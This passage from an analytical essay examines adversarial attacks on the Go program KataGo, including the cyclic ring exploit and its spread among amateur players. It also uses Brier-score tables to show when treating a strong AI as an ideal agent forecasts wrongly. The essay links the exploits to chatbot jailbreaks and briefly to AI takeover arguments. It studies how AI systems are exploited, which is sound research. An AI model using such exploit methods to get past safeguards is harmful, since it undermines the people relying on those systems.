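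The models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games, but none of the 24 models was reliable under attack. The models trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in at least 97% of the attacked games, even though random games contain a much wider range of positions than normal play. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games, but this rose to 86% when each game began with 30 random moves by each side. It had apparently learned which moves people make in familiar positions rather than the rules that make a move legal.

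These models don't search and aren't superhuman, and making an illegal move is a different kind of failure from losing a won game. But as with KataGo, a near-perfect record on ordinary positions hid errors that an opponent could bring about with legal moves, and here self-play can't be the cause. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned entirely from human games, yet it shares KataGo's blind spot and lost most of the games it played from ring positions.

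A limited program isn't always exploitable, though. Cepheus is almost unexploitable because limit hold'em is small enough to store in full. The explanation applies to learners that must generalise from a small part of a much larger game.

### People are limited learners too

Human players have blind spots too. Go has a long tradition of trick plays, sequences in which the natural reply is a mistake. But a player who falls for one can look up the correct reply and avoid the mistake next time. Novices learn to stop the cyclic attack just as easily, but KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack.

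People have this advantage without seeing more rings. Wu says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world. A person who understands liberties can count them around a shape they have never seen before, and will notice when they get back to the stone where they started. So scarce data can explain the blind spot only together with something about how these networks generalise from the data they have.

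The comparison favors people in one respect, because nobody has ever frozen a human player's mind and trained an adversary against it for a million games. Participants in the discussion below the explainer imagine doing this to a simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his generation. The explainer's author guesses that the adversary would find flaws, but none that a weak player could use. That guess seems plausible.

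### What would separate the explanations

The evidence suggests that the blind spots come mainly from a general weakness in how neural networks learn from examples, and that self-play and network design affect where they appear and how bad they are. The transformer misjudges rings even though it doesn't use convolution, and so does the convolutional network trained on human games instead of self-play. Both learned from games in which large rings are presumably rare, so a rule that ignored rings would have worked almost all the time. Self-play makes this worse because both players share the error, so it can survive however many games they play. The hybrid's results suggest that a better design reduces the problem, but we don't know by how much.

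This conclusion is tentative because no study has varied one factor at a time in full-strength programs. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had far less training than KataGo, and Ju and colleagues' networks were small and never faced an adversary trained to beat them.

A better experiment would train four Go programs, two convolutional and two hybrid, to about the same strength. One of each type would learn from ordinary self-play, and the other from self-play that often starts in strange artificial positions, including some kinds of ring but not others. Researchers would test all four on the kinds of ring left out of training, using capturing races simple enough for ordinary counting to settle who wins. They would then train a new adversary against each program, using the same amount of computing power for each.

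If both hybrids resisted attack and both convolutional programs lost, the main cause would be the network's design. If the two programs with varied starting positions resisted attack, the main cause would be narrow self-play. If all four lost to attacks that needed little compute, even attacks unrelated to rings, the cause would probably be this whole way of learning, and neither a new network nor a wider range of games would be enough to fix the problem.

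Researchers could run a cheaper experiment with KataGo's new transformer networks by training new adversaries against one of them and against a convolutional KataGo network of similar strength. If both networks learned from much the same games, a large difference in the results would come mostly from their design. The experiment wouldn't test the effect of self-play, since both networks depend on it.

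## When does the ideal-agent model still forecast correctly?

Someone who treats KataGo as an ideal agent will correctly forecast the result of almost every game it plays, but will be wrong about almost every game against the cyclic adversary. The ideal-agent model's accuracy therefore depends on how often KataGo meets such opponents. It also depends on what we want to forecast, because the model can be right about most of KataGo's moves and still be wrong about who wins.

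### What a wrong forecast costs

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared error:

cost = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to a KataGo win, and o is 1 if KataGo wins and 0 if it loses. The penalty is 0 for a perfect forecast, 1 for a fully confident wrong forecast, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, whoever wins.

Treating KataGo as optimal means forecasting that it will beat any imperfect player with probability close to 1. If we round that probability to 1, the forecast's error is 0 when KataGo wins and 1 when it loses, so the average error is the share of games KataGo loses. If KataGo loses one game in a thousand to ordinary opponents, the average error against them is 0.001. Against the cyclic adversary, which wins about 97% of games when KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the average error is about 0.97.

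Now suppose that a share q of KataGo's opponents are adversaries. Ignoring the rare losses to ordinary opponents,

average cost ≈ 0.97q

The table compares this forecaster with two others. One knows q but can't tell the opponents apart, so it always gives KataGo a probability of winning of 1 − 0.97q. The other recognises the adversary and gives KataGo a 3% chance against it and a 100% chance against everybody else.

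| Share of adversaries | "KataGo wins, probability 1" | Knows the share only | Recognises the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0097 | 0.0096 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When adversaries are rare, knowing how rare they are barely improves the forecast, but identifying one at the start of a game removes 97% of the forecasting error they cause. Once adversaries make up more than about 26% of opponents, the ideal-agent forecast is less accurate than always predicting 50%.

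The Brier score penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly. The logarithmic penalty that Wang and colleagues applied to KataGo's estimates becomes infinite if a forecast of exactly 1 is followed by a single loss, so a careful forecaster would stop at 99% or 99.9%. The average also counts every game equally. If the harm from one loss far outweighs the benefit of a thousand wins, even a very small q may be too large.

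The figure of 0.97 can also change. It falls when KataGo searches more. It dropped close to zero after KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, and stayed there until the researchers retrained the adversary. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how many attackers there are and which side has trained more recently.

### Who turns up to play

As far as anyone can tell, q was zero from KataGo's release in 2019 until researchers published the attack. It rose as the method spread. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player mentions that someone ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary amateur level, reported using the exploit successfully. The same player supposed that the KataGo bots on the KGS server were still running networks from before the developers' fix. One of the researchers commented below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a user of a Chinese video site also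 appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine extra stones.

A cash prize could raise q much faster. If a website charged $1 a game and paid $100 to anyone who beat its KataGo bot, an ordinary amateur would lose $1 a game and soon give up. A player who won 90% of the time with the cyclic attack would make an average of $89 a game and have good reason to keep playing. After a while, most of the bot's games could be against attackers, even if only a handful of people knew the method. The bot's excellent record from before the prize would then overstate its chance of winning the next game.

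Betting on a forecast can have the same effect. If a forecaster offers odds of a thousand to one that KataGo will win its next game against any challenger, most people will decline. Those who accept are unusually likely to know the attack, so q is higher in the games the forecaster bets on than in KataGo's games in general.

Anyone who profits from a wrong stock price pushes it towards the right one and so uses up the opportunity, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. KataGo's network doesn't change when somebody beats it, so the next player can exploit the same error. As more people exploit errors, a market becomes harder to beat, while the ideal-agent model's forecasts for a fixed program get worse. KataGo's developers correct the network by retraining it on positions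 it misjudged, but that takes months, and the operators of public bots then have to install the new version.

### Results, moves and estimates

The ideal-agent model can be right about most of the moves in a game and still predict the wrong winner. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo made 149 moves as Black and lost because it repeatedly neglected one ring of stones. Suppose that ten of those moves were serious mistakes. Someone who assumed that every move was about as good as the best available would have been right 93% of the time, but would still have expected KataGo to win.

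The ideal-agent model also gives spectators a way to interpret surprising moves. Yudkowsky and Soares write that chess players respect Magnus Carlsen enough that when he makes a move that looks bad, they look at the board again to see what they missed. This is a good habit for an amateur watching KataGo, who will usually be wrong about its supposed blunders. It fails when KataGo leaves a surrounded ring undefended, because the group really is about to die, as the amateur suspects, and the move has no deeper purpose.

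A spectator who has never heard of the attack could still have some grounds for trusting their own judgement about a capturing race. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a commenter who plays at about 3 dan (a strong amateur level) compares the basic facts about these races to theorems. If one group has 21 liberties and its rival has 20, a person can tell who wins a simple race without reading out the next 40 moves. A correct count of liberties is much stronger evidence than an impression that KataGo has blundered, because the count doesn't depend on being a better player than KataGo. Real races can include complications that make a simple count wrong, so the spectator also has to know when counting is enough.

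The third thing to forecast is the program's own estimates, which many spectators use to predict the result. Against the cyclic adversary, this is hardly better than assuming the program plays perfectly, because a forecaster who copied KataGo's usual estimate of 99% would incur a penalty of about 0.95 per game.

Checking those estimates against past results might not reveal the problem. Suppose that KataGo's 99% estimates are exactly right against ordinary opponents, and that 1% of them come from games against the adversary, of which it wins 3%. Overall it will win

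0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.98

of the games in which it claims 99%. A developer who saw 98% instead of 99% would probably conclude that the program was slightly overconfident in general. In fact its estimates would be perfect in most games and nearly worthless in a few.

### The same program seen by two observers

The weak form of the ideal-agent model holds for any observer who cannot predict the program's errors. With KataGo, it holds for a spectator who has never heard of the ring attack, but not for one who has read the game records and can therefore predict that KataGo's estimate will be too high.

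Yudkowsky and Soares call this idea relative efficiency. They say that Carlsen and the chess program Stockfish both make efficient moves relative to ordinary players. They stress that the gap in skill must be so large that when a move looks bad to you, you doubt your own analysis. If your opponent is only moderately better than you, you will correctly spot some of their blunders.

A wide gap in skill isn't always enough for the ideal-agent model to forecast correctly. KataGo is far stronger than a 5-kyu player, yet such a player can learn to recognise its error. Pelrine's general skill at Go presumably changed little while he studied the adversary's games, but KataGo stopped being efficient relative to him because he learned something a computer had found by playing about a million games. The claim in If Anyone Builds It is consistent with the Go results, because Yudkowsky and Soares say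 only that you shouldn't expect to find better moves than Carlsen's "unaided". But an observer with help from a computer, or from someone who has had such help, can't rely on that claim.

They also make fun of the idea that a ten-year-old in a film might beat Carlsen with moves too illogical for any professional to consider. The cyclic adversary's win over KataGo is uncomfortably similar, since it plays like a novice. However, the child in the film improvises. The researchers' hand-written attackers also played strangely, and they did badly once KataGo searched even a little. Strange play alone doesn't beat a strong program, so it is still good advice to distrust clever tricks thought up on the spot.

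Calling KataGo efficient "at Go, except for rings" narrows the ideal-agent model's domain and describes the known failures accurately, but a forecaster needs the list of exceptions in advance. In 2022 nobody would have thought to add "and except for captures that superko affects", the weakness that the gift attack later exploited.

### Does capability bring robustness?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their attack that making a system more capable isn't enough to make it robust, and that robustness will take a dedicated effort. They argue that KataGo failed badly despite several advantages, so many systems without those advantages probably will too. KataGo was superhuman by a wide margin, while the best language models of 2023 were still below human level at many tasks. Go is also an adversarial game, so a program that trains by trying to beat an opponent might be expected to handle hostile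 ones. And KataGo checks moves before playing them, by simulating thousands of continuations.

The later failure to defend Go programs strengthened this view. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, calls this work unusually strong evidence that it is hard to get advanced AI models to behave reliably as intended. Adam Gleave, who led the research, says in the same article that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they seem to have little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to break their rules.

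KataGo refutes the claim that superhuman average play guarantees robustness, but predicting how other systems will behave takes more evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and there is still no published attack of this kind on a top chess engine. They also thought that much more training against attacks could plausibly make KataGo impractical to exploit. The nine-round defence made some new attacks fail at 4,096 visits, but the strongest one still worked.

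Gleave's comparison with chatbots is reasonable but not conclusive. Go has simple rules, but the number of possible ring positions is vast, so a problem in Go isn't necessarily easier to fix than one elsewhere. A chatbot's operator can also block a user or add a separate filter, while KataGo has to keep playing its opponent. On the other hand, an attacker can type almost anything into a chatbot, whereas KataGo's opponent can only pass or play on one of at most 361 points.

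### Would anyone lose to an opponent with a frozen copy?

One objection is that the attack wasn't a fair test of KataGo's ability. The researchers had an unchanging copy that they could play as often as they liked. They could also look up its evaluation of any position and start with weaker versions. Nobody can do this to a human champion. In the *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* discussion, one commenter imagines a program that travels back in time to play a professional at the same moment millions of times. The program might find a type of position in which the professional always makes the same oversight. If so, KataGo's defeat shows only that a player can be beaten by someone who can study an unchanging copy of them and replay games against it.

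*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that this is ordinary match preparation. A chess player facing Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found of his favourite openings. We wouldn't normally say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. A person also can't memorise a winning reply to everything that might happen in a game, so the computer's discovery has to be compressed into something general enough to use in new positions, which is what players call a strategy or an insight. A critic in the same discussion answers that playing millions of games against a perfect copy of Carlsen would go well beyond preparation, and that it would be doubtful whether the human had really won.

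This dispute is mostly about who deserves the credit, and a forecaster doesn't need to settle it. A forecaster does need to know whether real opponents can get a copy of the program. Anyone can download KataGo, and most programs keep the same network while people use them, so an attacker normally faces a network that doesn't change. The attacker may not need a copy of the program they want to beat. Pelrine had no access to the network of the KGS bot he beat. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker could develop an exploit on a public system and then use it against a private one. In a comment below the explainer, the researchers mention a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudge ring positions just as KataGo does, though the team hadn't confirmed this at the time.

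The amount of compute needed to find an exploit is a better reason to think KataGo is safe, but only until someone finds one and publishes it. Training the first cyclic adversary took a lot of compute, but afterward anyone with the game records and enough skill at Go could repeat the attack.

### Would a system that learns or reasons notice the trap?

Other commenters in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* say that a person who loses to a trick remembers it, or hears about it from someone else, but a program keeps losing until somebody retrains it. One adds that a person caught once or twice would think about what they had misunderstood, which KataGo can't do.

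The forecast "wins, probability 1" is more accurate for a player that learns from its losses, as the Brier score shows (lower is better). If every opponent in a 100-game series uses an exploit, and the player loses the first game and then defends correctly, the forecast's average score is 0.01. For the fixed KataGo network, it is about 0.97. For a player that learns from each loss but meets a new variation every ten games, it is 0.1. KataGo's successive networks are closest to this last player, but learning each defense took a great deal of training, which the developers had to arrange.

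Some commenters doubt that people learn so reliably. Con artists and cult recruiters succeed with well-known tricks, and people in abusive relationships may respond to the same manipulation many times. A sceptic replies that no stage magician can win at Go by confusing the opponent with a weird sequence of moves. Both may be right, because feedback in Go is unusually clear. Captured stones come off the board, so the player can see which group died. A fraud victim may not find out for months, and might never work out what went wrong.

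A commenter on Arbital's page about efficiency tries to turn the page's self-correction argument into a proof that a superintelligence would have no errors that people could predict. The commenter assumes that the system corrects any bias it knows about and that it is better than humans at predicting the errors in its own predictions.

The conclusion follows, but KataGo satisfies neither premise, because its network is fixed and people who know the attack predict its errors far better than it does. Its search is a limited form of self-checking, but it relies on the same value head that produced the error. A general reasoner could count the ring's liberties by another method and compare the answers. KataGo's defeat is therefore weak evidence about a system that checks its beliefs independently and acts on what it finds.

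The argument doesn't show that any particular system is like this, though. The commenter makes the second premise true by definition, so a system that fails to predict its own errors doesn't count as a superintelligence. To use the argument in a forecast, we would first have to test whether the system notices its mistakes. A superhuman record at the task isn't enough, because KataGo had one and still didn't notice its mistakes.

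### The word "superhuman"

The title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* came out of a dispute. An earlier version described Go as "unsolved", in reply to people who casually say that AI has "solved" chess. Commenters objected that a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, which is different from an AI being superhuman at it. The author dropped the word but kept the claim that programs which lose to people in this way aren't superhuman. One critic still found the framing misleading because the winning strategy came from a program trained with a substantial fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. The author replied that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score doesn't show where the knowledge came from.

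The researchers also changed how they described the programs' strength. The first version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, called KataGo with search "near-superhuman", while the later title uses "superhuman". In a 2024 Scientific American article, Gleave said the team had started to say "typically superhuman", and KataGo's creator, David Wu, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

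Wu's wording is the most useful for forecasting because it prompts the forecaster to ask who the opponent is. Without a qualification like his, common ways of measuring superiority give absurd answers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging the gap between two chess players by how many pieces the stronger one can give away and still win. In Go, the stronger player gives extra stones instead. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won, while Shin Jin-seo took two from KataGo and still lost a game, so by this measure Pelrine would be far stronger than Shin. No single statement about whether KataGo is better than people would have predicted both results.

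People who disagree about the word can still agree on the forecasts. KataGo will beat a professional who doesn't know its weaknesses. The 2022 network will usually lose to a strong amateur who knows them, unless its operator has patched it. Nobody can forecast the newest networks' results with much confidence, because no one has published the result of training an adversary against them.

### From board games to general systems

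Some of these lessons apply to a trading program or a chatbot as much as to KataGo. A system's average results come from the opponents and situations it has met, so they can't show how it will do against someone who searches for its errors. A system's confidence isn't an independent check on its judgement if both come from the same network.

The attacker's 97% win rate in Go doesn't carry over to settings outside games. In Go, misjudging a single ring of stones can decide the game, and the rules give the attacker a fresh start and an equal number of turns every time. Outside games, an error might lose the system a little money or time but leave its larger plan intact. The attacker may also lack the resources to exploit the error. For example, someone who knows exactly how a rival company's planning software goes wrong still needs a product to sell before they can take advantage of it.

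The number of attempts also matters. The adversary lost a great many games before it learned to win, and losing used up only computing time. An opponent who meets a capable system for the first time, with no copy to practise on and no published exploit to use, is like a Go player facing KataGo in 2020. The ideal-agent model would have forecast the result of that game correctly, even though KataGo already had the blind spot.

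This limits how reassuring the exploits should be. The LessWrong user who started the discussion of Pelrine's win took it as evidence that current machine learning lacks something important, which might make such systems less dangerous. Another commenter gave the usual response, that a system doesn't need to withstand every specially designed attack to take over the world. The first user accepted that there was no direct link, but argued that a learner with such strange gaps probably has other weaknesses too. That may be true, but KataGo had the same gaps during the years when no human player could beat it.
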